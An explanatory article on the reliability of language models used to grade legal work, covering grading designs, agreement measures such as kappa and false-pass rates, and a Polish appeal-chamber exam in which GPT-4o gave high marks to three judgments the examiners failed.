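# Reliability of LLM-based evaluation in the legal sector: when human verification is required

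## How language models are used to evaluate legal work

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to written instructions. Lawyers mostly use LLMs for drafting and research. Universities, software companies and researchers also use them to grade legal work. They give the model a piece of work and a description of what good work looks like, then ask for a score, a ranking or a pass/fail verdict. A model used this way is an LLM grader. The research literature calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", a term that can be confusing in a legal context.

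Language models are used to grade legal work because legal answers are hard to grade by other means. A legal opinion applies rules to facts in free prose, may run to many pages, and can be right in more than one way, so software cannot mark it as easily as a multiple-choice test. Older software compared such a text with a model solution by counting shared words, which works badly in law, where "the company is liable" and "the company is not liable" share almost every word. Human experts do better, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree a good deal. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites an experiment in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 German mock-exam scripts. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

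### One evaluation, step by step

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 Thai bar examination answers. All of them worked from the question, the candidate's answer, a reference answer and the official marking scale.

One question is whether a seller can demand payment from a company for 20 refrigerators that two of its dismissed directors ordered in its name and kept. The shareholders had just replaced the directors, and the company had registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it when the two placed the order.

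According to the reference answer, which the examiners wrote before the exam, the seller can. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company rely on the registered change. Section 1023/1 makes an exception for third parties who acted in good faith, and nothing suggests that the seller knew of the dismissal. This half of the question is worth five of the ten points.

A Thai Bar Council regulation sets the marking scale for every essay question. The scale has eight tiers, based on whether the final answer matches the reference and how good the reasoning is. A right answer with very good reasoning earns 9 or 10 points. A right answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point, which is less than the 2 to 4 points given for a wrong answer with good reasoning.

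The model then receives instructions, usually called the prompt, that specify what to compare and what form the reply should take. In this study, each model had to pick a tier, choose a score within that tier's range, and justify it. The researchers configured the models so that their answers would vary as little as possible between runs.

The model returns a score and reasons for it. A reader can use the reasons to check the score against the exam script, but they do not establish whether the score is right. Some candidates reached the correct result on the refrigerators but cited only section 1023 and left out the decisive exception. The regulation does not specify how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points, the other two gave them 6 to 8, and 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the higher range. The examiners had not agreed on a correct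 score, so a better prompt could not have produced one.

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes all LLM-based evaluations in the same terms. The model receives criteria, the item to evaluate and sometimes a reference. It returns a result, which may include an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Legal graders differ mainly in what the designer gives the model to measure the work against.

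### Four designs

The simplest design is comparison with a reference answer. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Case Law* to grade answers to questions about South Korean fire-safety regulation, a body of statutes and technical standards whose provisions constantly refer to one another. The questions came from a government petition portal, where officers of the National Fire Agency had already answered them. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the question, the official answer and the answer being graded. Its prompt required it to return 1 if the answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official one, and 0 if not, without any explanation.

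A single reference answer covers only one way of solving a problem. Lawyers often reach a tenable result another way, and the reference answer gives no standard for assessing it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems) of German public-law exam cases, addresses this by prompting its three graders to credit departures from the reference answer only if they are legally sound. This leaves the hardest question to the model, which must assess an argument that the expert never wrote down.

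A generic rubric is a list of criteria that fits any question. *BenGER* (2026), another German benchmark, has its grader score ten dimensions, including the correctness of the result, the identification of issues, the application of rules to facts, organisation and terminology. The scores add up to a total out of 100, which a conversion key maps to the German scale of 0 to 18. *BenGER* also gives the grader a reference solution. General criteria are enough for a model to judge whether an essay is well organised, but checking whether the essay found the right issues requires knowing what they are. Nagl cites a study in which models graded German criminal-law cases with neither a sample solution nor a rubric, and their marks had almost no correlation with the human ones.

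A task-specific rubric supplies that knowledge. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 research questions on US law. For each question, practising attorneys wrote yes-or-no criteria, nine on average, that they considered individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a correct answer. A sample question with twelve criteria concerns a Virginia haulage firm that wants to stop paying for two leased refrigerated trailers after their compressors fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The grader decides each criterion separately, so a reader can see which ones an answer fails to meet. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which is built on Brazilian examinations for magistrates, the graders also receive the official rubric, but they return a single score from 0 to 10 with a brief justification.

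The method of combining verdicts on individual criteria matters as much as the verdicts themselves. Drozdov and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources check out, because one missed exception can reverse a legal conclusion. By that rule, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, although the same answers earned 85.4% of the available credit under the usual method of adding up points.

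Nagl considers a rubric written for the task the strongest way to align an LLM grader with human graders. It is also expensive. Each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four hours of attorneys' time. A rubric also doesn't catch every fatal mistake. On a Polish exam, an LLM grader that had the official criteria gave high marks to judgments that the examiners had failed.

In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale, and many such choices yield a ranking. Attorneys themselves seem to order answers more reliably this way. In an experiment that Nagl cites, practising attorneys who compared answers in pairs recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely reflected it. However, the experimenters had produced the quality levels artificially. A preference is also only relative, so the better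 of two contracts may still be defective.

Chae and colleagues graded the same answers by reference comparison and by pairwise comparison, and got very different results. Given the relevant provisions, GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the questions correctly by the reference comparison, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered 18.0% correctly. When the grader instead had to choose between a model's answer and the official one, it preferred GPT-4o's in 17.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B's in 17.4%, so the gap between the models fell from 41 percentage points to 0.1. Pairwise graders also tend to favour an answer because it appears first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a model can repeat its own verdicts almost perfectly and still have a severe bias of this kind, so consistency alone is weak evidence that its verdicts are sound.

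### Who relies on the result

Benchmarks use the grades to rank systems. Developers use the rankings to improve their systems, and law firms use them to choose between systems. A consistent bias towards leniency, or towards one style of answer, does much more damage here than one wrong grade among thousands. Companies also run similar tests in-house. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workload of thousands of query-document pairs a month at Bloomberg Law, a legal information service, and reports tests of several models as graders for it. The lawyers who use the search product depend on those grades without seeing them.

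Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues built an automated grader for German law exams because the number of scripts is growing and too few qualified people are available to mark them (abstract reprinted in Speck, 2026, *Lunar et al.: GradeLegal*). They also note that state exam grades strongly influence careers in Germany. Students rely on these grades, as do the employers who later read their certificates. On a practice exam, the grade is only feedback, and a grading mistake means the student revises some of the wrong material.

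Lawyers use language models to check drafts and citations as part of their legal work. They ask whether a brief is complete, whether the cases it cites exist and support its claims, and whether those cases are still good law. The lawyer relies on the model's reply directly, and the client and the court rely on it indirectly. Citations need a separate check because an answer can be complete in substance and still rest on bad sources. In 4.3% of the runs in *Legal Research Bench*, the answer satisfied every criterion and failed only because a cited link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed.

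Unlike exams and benchmarks, live drafts have no reference answer. The grader must rely on generic criteria and on whatever law it has learned or can look up. Nagl cites research in which graders without a reference agreed with experts only on questions they could answer themselves. If this also holds for drafts, a model's review is weakest on the points that a similar model is likely to have got wrong when writing the draft. Good results on benchmarks that gave the grader the solution therefore apply only partly to live drafts.

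In document review, a model sorts a litigant's files into those the other side is entitled to see and those it is not. The opposing party and the court rely on this sorting, although neither sees the files that were left out. They care most about recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds.

### How far a person is involved

The harm a wrong grade can do also depends on whether someone checks it before it takes effect. In human-in-the-loop verification, a qualified person examines each evaluation and can change it before it is used. The reviewer needs time and access to the underlying work, because approving scores without examining that work does not verify them.

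Escalation sends a case to a person when a rule or a sign of uncertainty flags it. Nagl suggests flagging answers that take an approach the rubric does not cover, answers that contradict themselves, criteria the model could not apply, and marks close to the pass line. The model's confidence is not enough as a signal because it misses the dangerous errors, which are wrong grades given with high confidence. Escalation also does not always save much labour. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, about 70% of the items had to go to humans before the results were as accurate as human grading.

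With sampling, a person checks a random portion of the grades. This gives an estimate of the error rate but corrects only the errors in that portion. If 300 of 10,000 grades are wrong and a reviewer checks 500, the reviewer will find about 15 errors, and about 285 will remain.

In standalone use, a model's grade takes effect without anyone reviewing the individual case. *Legal Research Bench* uses a model this way, after a test of the grader. Three attorneys and three candidate models each judged 341 criteria drawn from 45 answers, and the model the researchers then selected graded all 5,369 answers (13 systems, 413 questions each) alone. This is reasonable for ranking systems. It would be much riskier if each answer were advice to a client, because the attorneys had tested the grader on a small sample and had seen almost none of the results.

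### What the agreement figures mean

Whether a human needs to check a grader's work depends on how often the grader errs. Researchers report this using several measures, which assess different things.

Correlation shows whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. A value of 1 means they do so perfectly, and 0 means there is no relation. Correlation does not show whether the marks are at the same level. Nagl points out that it can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. That error would not matter in a ranking of AI systems, but in a German law exam, where 4 points are a pass, it would turn a failing 2 into a passing 5.

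Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the grader and the human give the same verdict. It can differ widely from rank correlation on the same data. When Pradhan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of legal documents from 1 to 4, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings but matched them exactly in only 56% of cases.

Some agreement is luck. Two people who each pass most answers will often coincide even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

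kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is complete agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce. The fire-safety study of Chae and colleagues provides the numbers for a worked example. Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts, and the answers fell into four groups:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
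| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Observed agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the grader had assigned its passes at random. Both would mark "correct" in 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of cases and "incorrect" in 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, for a total of 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be larger. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, the grader agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.59.

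Kappa becomes erratic when almost all verdicts are the same. Suppose that a grader and a lawyer each fail five answers out of 100, with no overlap. They agree on 90 answers, but chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, encountered this effect, known as the kappa paradox. Pradhan and colleagues recommend other coefficients for such data. For a safety check, though, the low kappa is informative because the grader missed every answer that the lawyer considered defective, which the 90% agreement rate does not show.

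The false-pass rate is the share of defective work that a grader accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of sound work that it rejects. In the fire-safety study, the humans considered 28.0% of the answers incorrect. The grader passed some of these, amounting to 0.9% of all answers, so its false-pass rate was 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2%. The humans considered the other 72.0% correct, and the grader rejected some of these, amounting to 10.8% of all answers, so its false-fail rate was 15%. This grader was strict. A person who rechecked only its passes would find a mistake in about one of 69, while more than one in four of the answers it rejected were sound.

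Because the grader was stricter than the humans, it passed 62.1% of the answers, while they passed 72.0%. A report based on the grader alone would have understated the system's accuracy by about ten percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a sample labelled by humans to estimate how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails correct ones, and correcting the share of answers it passed for these errors.

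All these figures depend on the human verdicts being correct, which is not certain in this study. The two researchers who rated the answers had the official answers and the relevant provisions and agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but they were not legal experts. One of the "false fails" concerned smoke and fire detectors on open-air vehicle ramps. The official answer named one exemption that might apply and advised the questioner to consult the fire station, while the model listed eight kinds of exempt places, including bathrooms. The human raters accepted the list, but a specialist might have rejected it, as the grader did. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long overtaken, was also marking its own answers. The numbers are therefore more useful for explaining the measures than for judging what graders can do today. Whether a model could replace a human marker is a separate question. The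 alternative annotator test addresses it by comparing the model with the individual members of a human panel.

If the two error cells of the table were swapped, the grader would wrongly pass 10.8% of all answers and wrongly fail 0.9%. Agreement would still be 88.3%, and kappa would still be 0.74 because its formula treats the grader and the human alike. But the false-pass rate, the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, would rise from 3.2% to 28.5%.

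Two of the candidate graders that Drozdov and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, while Gemini wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%. Of the criteria that the attorneys had marked as unmet, GPT-5.4 passed about 17% and Gemini about 9%. The researchers chose GPT-5.4. That choice makes sense for ranking models, because GPT-5.4's errors nearly cancel out and its overall pass rate came closest to the attorneys'. A law office that wanted to stop defective research before it reached a client would have had reason to choose Gemini.

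## The Polish exam in which failed judgments received high marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber (Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza) decides disputes about public contracts, such as a company's claim that a public buyer wrongly rejected its bid. Companies filed 5,986 appeals in 2025, according to the chamber's annual report, *Informacja o działalności Krajowej Izby Odwoławczej w 2025 roku* (2026). In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models sit the chamber's entrance exam and used a fourth, GPT-4o, to grade the judgments they wrote. GPT-4o gave each judgment at least 85 points out of 100, but the official examining committee failed all three.

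The Public Procurement Office, which supports the chamber's work, started the study to find out where language models could help the chamber's members. Karp and colleagues also studied LLM grading because they think legal work has to be correct every time, so a grader that is correct on average is not good enough.

### The exam

Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów z dnia 22 lutego 2021 r* (2021), a regulation in Poland's journal of laws, sets the exam's rules. Candidates have one hour to answer 50 single-choice questions worth two points each. They then have two hours to resolve a written case worth up to 100 points, with 90 for substance and 10 for language and style. A candidate needs at least 50 points in each written part to reach the interview, which is worth up to 30 points.

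Karp and colleagues also report that, in the written case, a judgment with a cardinal error fails even if it earns 50 points. A cardinal error is a mistake so serious that the work's other merits cannot make up for it. The regulation contains no such rule, so this condition rests on their account of the marking. The three judgments would have failed even without it.

In the 2025 case, a public buyer had rejected a company's offer because one of its documents was incomplete. Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law provides for buyers to request missing documents, but Article 107(3) prohibits bidders from supplementing some of them. According to the reference answer, the prohibition did not apply because the faulty document was unrelated to the criteria for evaluating offers, so the buyer should have asked for the missing material. The company therefore wins the appeal, and the buyer must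 evaluate the offers again and pay costs of 18,760 złoty. Candidates also had to address procedural points, such as a filing deadline that fell on a Saturday and an appeal fee that was 5,000 złoty too high.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The models took the exam after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits, but unlike the candidates, they could search a database of earlier rulings and legal commentary. The researchers did not know the questions in advance and submitted each model's first output without corrections. GPT-4.1 scored 74 points on the knowledge test and Bielik scored 70. Claude scored only 40 because, with its provider's limit on requests, it had time to answer only 30 of the 50 questions.

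### How the committee marked the judgments

Gov.pl's *Informacja o powołaniu Komisji kwalifikacyjnej* lists seven examiners, including the chamber's president and vice-president. The committee gave GPT-4.1's judgment 37 points, Claude's 30 and Bielik's 8, and found errors in each that would have disqualified a candidate.

GPT-4.1's judgment looked almost professional. It earned 18 of the 20 points for construction, which covers the mandatory parts of the ruling and the reasons. But it relied on irrelevant case law and, as the examiners put it, "invented a problem not present in the case".

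Claude reached a largely correct result through bad reasoning. Its judgment cited articles that do not exist, misidentified the type of signature on the appeal and contradicted itself. The judgment failed because the exam gives far more weight to the application of the law than to the outcome. A grader that compared only outcomes would have missed these errors.

Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal and ruled on claims nobody had made. It also confused the prohibition in Article 107(3) with the question of whether the offer met the buyer's requirements. The examiners considered the text too terse to follow.

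According to Karp and colleagues, all three judgments named a panel of three, although a single adjudicator was to hear the case. The law provides for three members when a contract reaches the EU value thresholds, but the president of Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza can assign just one. The chamber reports that single members heard 87% of appeals in 2025.

### What GPT-4o received and how it scored

The researchers gave GPT-4o eight criteria from the committee's documents, each with a maximum number of points, and a twelve-item reference answer. They told it to act as a senior adjudicator in Polish law, read critically, and list the deficiencies behind each score. They did not tell it the pass mark or the rule on cardinal errors. They also did not give it the case file, so it could check the facts in a judgment only against the reference answer.

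In each cell below, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 vs 15 | 10 vs 18 | 1 vs 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 vs 28 | 0 vs 28 | 0 vs 28 |
| Factual analysis (30) | 5 vs 27 | 8 vs 27 | 4 vs 25 |
| Logic, or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 vs 10 | 5 vs 9 | 0 vs 9 |
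| Language and style (10) | 7 vs 8 | 7 vs 8 | 3 vs 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 vs 88 | 30 vs 90 | 8 vs 85 |

The totals differ by 51, 60 and 77 points, or 188 points combined. Legal provisions and factual analysis account for 146 of these. On language, GPT-4o's marks for GPT-4.1 and Claude were within one point of the committee's, but it gave Bielik five points more than the committee did. The marks in the fourth row are not directly comparable, because the committee graded the flow of the reasoning, while GPT-4o graded the wording of the ruling. This mismatch explains little of the difference in totals, since only ten points are at stake.

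GPT-4o also distinguished much less between better and worse judgments than the committee did. The gap between the best and worst judgments was 29 points in the committee's grades and five in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o ranked Claude first, whereas the committee preferred GPT-4.1. A developer who used GPT-4o's grades to choose a model would have concluded that Bielik was nearly as good as the other two.

GPT-4o's comments help show where its grading went wrong. It identified that Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3) where it should have considered Article 107(2), the central legal point of the case, but called this a "minor discrepancy" and awarded 28 of 30 points. It described the provisions cited in Claude's judgment as correctly referenced, although the committee had found that some do not exist. It also criticised GPT-4.1's judgment for unclear section headings and parts of Bielik's for being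 too wordy.

Some of the errors GPT-4o missed required no legal judgement to detect. The committee faulted all three texts for their handling of costs. The reference answer specified the amount, the party that had to pay and the legal basis, yet GPT-4o never commented on costs. The instructions may partly explain the missed errors. The researchers told GPT-4o to assess whether each judgment included the required reasoning, conclusion and provisions, and a grader can do that without penalising wrong elements that appear beside the right ones.

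With these marks, the models would have been competitive candidates. Eight people sat the exam for 13 places, and six qualified. Urząd Zamówień Publicznych's *Informacja o zakończeniu postępowania kwalifikacyjnego dla kandydatów na członków Krajowej Izby Odwoławczej* lists their totals, including the interview, as between 138.8 and 188.6 out of 230. GPT-4.1 scored 74 points on the knowledge test and received 88 from GPT-4o for its judgment, a total of 162. Even without an interview, that is more than three of the six successful candidates had. Bielik would have had 155 points, more than two of them. With the committee's marks, GPT-4.1 had 111 points and Bielik 78.

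### Near-perfect results on formal requirements

The models did much better at a narrower task. Before considering the merits of an appeal, an adjudicator checks whether the company filed it in time, paid the right fee, notified the buyer and met other formal requirements. To test this step, Karp and colleagues assembled 101 cases, most of them real appeals that the chamber had decided. One researcher checked the data against the source documents. The models extracted 16 items from each case. Ordinary software then calculated the filing deadline and built the formal part of the judgment from prewritten sentences.

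On the nine items that were dates, amounts, counts or units, GPT-4.1 was right 98.1% of the time on average. On the seven yes-or-no items, it achieved an average F1 score of 97.3%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that the model was right to flag, with recall, the share of all cases of that kind that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten appeals are late, and a model flags eight appeals as late, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F1 score, which low precision or low recall reduces, is 0.67.

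F1 is useful when one answer is rare. Only 4% of the appeals in this dataset were late, so a program that labelled every appeal timely would be 96% accurate, but its F1 score for late appeals would be zero because it found none of them. Its F1 score for timely appeals, however, would be 98%. A high F1 score is therefore reassuring only if it is calculated for the cases that matter.

Karp and colleagues concluded that leading models can carry out this step but that a person must still review the results, and their figures support that caution. GPT-4.1's error rates on the 16 items add up to about 27%, so between about five and 27 of every 100 cases contained at least one error, depending on how often errors fell in the same case. Not every error would change the outcome of an appeal, but a wrong date or fee could.

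Reviewing this work is comparatively easy, because a person can look up each date or payment in the file. The paper predicts a large productivity gain, 30–40% for preliminary analysis and drafting, but none of its experiments measured time saved. The test covered only extracting information, not spotting mistakes in a formal check written by someone else. The 16 items did not include the size of the panel, which the models got wrong in the exam.

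### Does the study justify mandatory human verification?

Karp and colleagues conclude that using LLMs for evaluation in the legal sector is "premature and potentially hazardous" without exhaustive validation and mandatory human-in-the-loop verification. Their main concern, which the examiners shared, is false assurance, meaning unjustified confidence in work because it scored well. A high grade can hide severe defects, and someone without legal expertise may then rely on the work and lose a case or file an invalid document.

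GPT-4o gave high marks to three seriously defective judgments even though it had the official criteria and a correct solution, so having both does not make an LLM grader safe. Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens. Applying the pass mark of 50 to GPT-4o's scores gives three false passes in three attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-pass rate runs from roughly 29% to 100%. The lower end is 29% because a grader with that true false-pass rate would have about a 2.5% chance (0.29³) of passing all three. The actual uncertainty is greater because this calculation treats the judgments as independent, when they all concerned one case and the models had written them with the same research system.

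GPT-4o also did not grade any judgments that the committee had passed. The study therefore cannot show how often GPT-4o would reject sound work, or whether it would have given a good judgment a clearly higher mark. A grader that gave about 88 points to any tidy legal text would have produced much the same results.

Karp and colleagues tested only one grader, an older model, and reported a single set of marks from it. Without repeated grading, the difference between 85 and 90 could reflect either the judgments or chance. The results also do not carry over to newer models. The GPT-5.4 grader that Drozdov and colleagues chose agreed with attorneys on most criteria, although checking research answers against yes-or-no criteria is a different task from marking judgments.

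The committee's marks also have limits. Karp and colleagues give one mark per criterion and no measure of agreement among the examiners. Under the rules in Dziennik Ustaw, the committee decides unanimously or, failing that, by majority vote, so there is no independent second mark to compare. In Poland's exam for judges, by contrast, two examiners marked each script independently, according to KSSiP (2026), the national school for judges and prosecutors.

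Ordinary disagreement between examiners is unlikely to explain the results. Even with the many markers in the German mock-exam experiment that Nagl cites, the average gap between the highest and lowest marks for a script was equivalent to about 36 points out of 100. GPT-4o's marks differed from the Polish committee's by at least 51 points.

Bias is harder to exclude because the examiners knew that language models had written these three scripts, whereas human candidates' scripts carry code numbers. The researchers had planned a blind comparison but gave it up because the law barred them from disclosing the exam questions before the recruitment results were out. The examiners maintained that the judgments were so much worse than those of human candidates that knowing their origin made no difference. Their assurance is weak evidence, since people are poor judges of their own bias. The specific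 errors are stronger evidence, because citing an article that does not exist or dating a judgment before the appeal is a mistake whatever the examiner thinks of AI.

These results support mandatory human verification less firmly. The researchers had not validated GPT-4o as a grader before using it, so its failure supports their demand for validation at least as strongly as their demand for a human check. A trial on a few scripts with known marks might well have exposed the problem. The study also did not have a person review GPT-4o's grades, so it does not measure how many of the errors such a review would have caught. A quick review might not have been enough, since the judgments initially seemed legally valid to the examiners themselves, who found the faults only when they read more closely.

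## What LLM graders miss in legal answers

Research on other legal tasks helps explain how defective work can earn a good score, as it did in the Polish exam. Some causes lie in the grading model, but a better model would not remove those that lie in the marking scheme, the reference answer or the scope of the check.

### Complete structure, shallow substance

Much legal analysis follows a fixed sequence of steps, and a language model can reproduce them without doing the analysis well. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) examined this using European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression. In these cases the court asks whether the state interfered with that freedom, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received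 the facts of each case, wrote a legal assessment and predicted the outcome.

Three senior law students trained in the court's case law and three LLM graders (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared these assessments with the court's own reasoning. They recorded whether each of the four steps was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. The students covered 22 cases, with assessments written under three different prompts.

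The students found the steps in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt, and each grader agreed with them on whether a step was present at least 96% of the time. Everything GPT-5.4 wrote would have received nearly full marks under a rubric based only on whether an answer addresses each step.

*Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, shows what such a rubric would miss. The court accepted the restriction because prison staff could not reasonably search large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, a problem that published books do not pose in the same way. Two of GPT-5.4's assessments discussed necessity but omitted this reason, and both scored 2 out of 5 for the step. One of them also suggested that the restriction had no proper legal basis, which would have settled the case, but moved to the next step without deciding the issue. That assessment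 relied partly on a Turkish ruling that a higher court later overturned.

To measure how far the raters agreed, Raina and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it works for more than two raters and can treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is interpreted like kappa, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than chance would predict. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the LLM graders and only 0.09 among the students. But each grader's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average (0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5). Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are reliable but not valid, because they are consistent with one another but not with people.

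The students' low alpha makes this conclusion less secure. Raina and colleagues attribute the low figure to the narrow range of the ratings, most of which were 4 or 5. The students came within one point of each other 87% of the time, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement when the range is so narrow. Two people who toss a coin to choose between 4 and 5 are never more than one point apart, yet their alpha is about zero. The students therefore rarely disagreed by much, despite the low alpha, but their 87% agreement does not establish that they could tell a good assessment from a slightly better one.

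The students' average rating is a poor standard for judging the graders. If one student's ratings have a reliability of roughly 0.09, the usual formula for averaging raters gives the average of three a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect grader's correlation with that average would then be only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23). Compared with this rough maximum, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not so bad. The graders' higher alpha may also be partly due to how often they recorded steps as missing. With the plainest prompt, they did so for 8% of steps, while the students did so for 4%. Each missing step scores 0, which widens the range of ratings and raises alpha if the graders agree on which steps are missing. The study gives no reason to think that the graders could replace the students, but it cannot establish whose ratings were more accurate.

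Checking whether the predicted outcomes were correct would not have exposed the shallow reasoning. GPT-5.4 predicted 77% to 82% of outcomes correctly, but the court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have done about as well. The average comprehensiveness rating was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for incorrect ones.

Chae and colleagues found a simpler form of the same problem in their Korean fire-safety study. The answers that GPT-4o wrongly passed were often generic and lacked a necessary detail, such as the role of the Ministry of National Defense. The human raters had marked these answers down for imprecision.

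### How a fatal error disappears in the total

A grader can identify every defect correctly and still pass defective work if the marking scheme simply adds up points. Suppose a lawyer's memo advises a client that it has three years to sue, although a special statute gives it only one year, which has already passed. Everything else in the memo is excellent. With the weights of the Polish exam, the memo would score as follows:

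| Criterion | Maximum | Memo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 20 | 20 |
| Applicable law | 30 | 0 |
| Factual analysis | 30 | 30 |
| Logic | 10 | 10 |
| Language and style | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

With a pass mark of 50, the memo passes comfortably, although the client has no claim left to bring. Even a weaker memo would pass if it earned 50 of the 70 points available for everything other than the applicable law. A zero on the law would guarantee a fail only if the law accounted for more than half of all points, because at 50 points an otherwise perfect memo would still reach the pass mark.

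A cardinal-error rule solves this by treating certain errors separately from the point total. If the scheme lists "applies the wrong limitation period" as a cardinal error, a memo that makes it fails even with 70 points. Milder versions cap the total or require a minimum score for the applicable law. Nagl points out that examiners disagree about which errors should be enough on their own to fail an answer, and that the German literature therefore recommends defining them before marking begins.

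Under such a rule, a single mistaken finding fails a sound answer, and the risk grows with the number of errors on the list. If a grader checks for ten cardinal errors and wrongly reports each one 2% of the time, it will fail about 18% of flawless answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming that the false alarms are independent.

The rule also depends on the grader detecting the error. The rule would probably have changed nothing in the Polish exam, since GPT-4o gave all three judgments almost full marks for their legal provisions. A grader may also detect an error without adjusting the mark. For example, the Thai bar exam's marking scale caps a right answer with unusable reasoning at 1 point. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that comments from GPT-5.4 Mini, one of their 26 graders, consistently identified a candidate's reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but the model then placed the answer in the tier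 for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. Its average mark for the 150 exam answers was 6.39 points, compared with averages of 4.6 to 5.1 for the other raters.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a different fault. It wrote coherent comments but gave each of the 15 answers in the main comparison either 3.5 or 7.5 points. Someone who read only the two models' comments would have had little reason to doubt their marks.

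### Answers that depart from the reference

Comparison with a reference answer can penalise a candidate who took another defensible route. Nagl illustrates this with an exam in which the answer to one question decides whether the next arises. Suppose four points are available for discussing whether the parties concluded a contract, and six for discussing whether the seller breached it. The reference answer says there was a contract. A candidate who argues defensibly that there was none has no reason to discuss a breach. A grader that follows the reference will award at most four of ten points, although the candidate made no mistake. Raising the score in proportion, to ten out of ten, would be too generous, because the candidate did less work than the others. The examiner therefore has to decide how to score such an answer.

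Follow-on errors cause a related problem. A candidate who starts a 15-day period on the wrong date will arrive at the wrong deadline, even after counting the days correctly. A grader that compares each step with the reference will mark both the start date and the deadline as wrong. German examination law treats this as punishing one mistake twice, according to Nagl. But a grader told to excuse follow-on errors may also excuse a candidate who counted the days incorrectly, because every date after a wrong start date will differ from the reference anyway.

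Most of these mistakes are false fails, but attempts to avoid them can produce false passes. A grader told to accept tenable alternatives may also accept a bad argument because it is well written. If a candidate contradicts themselves, arguing on one page that there was a contract and on another that there was not, a lenient grader can award points for whichever version scores better.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Nagl reports that in *BenGER*, the German benchmark, the grader disagreed with human markers most about presentation and about results that candidates had reached by a different route from the reference solution. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to reject answers that were more specific than a brief official answer. But as of October 2026, Nagl had found no study that systematically tested a grader of legal answers with defensible alternatives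 or follow-on errors.

Examiners in the Thai study also disagreed about how to grade candidates who left out the decisive exception in the refrigerator question. One of the three examiners took a stricter view than the others, and none of the 26 models consistently adopted it. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving the three disputed answers 1, 0.5 and 5.5 points.

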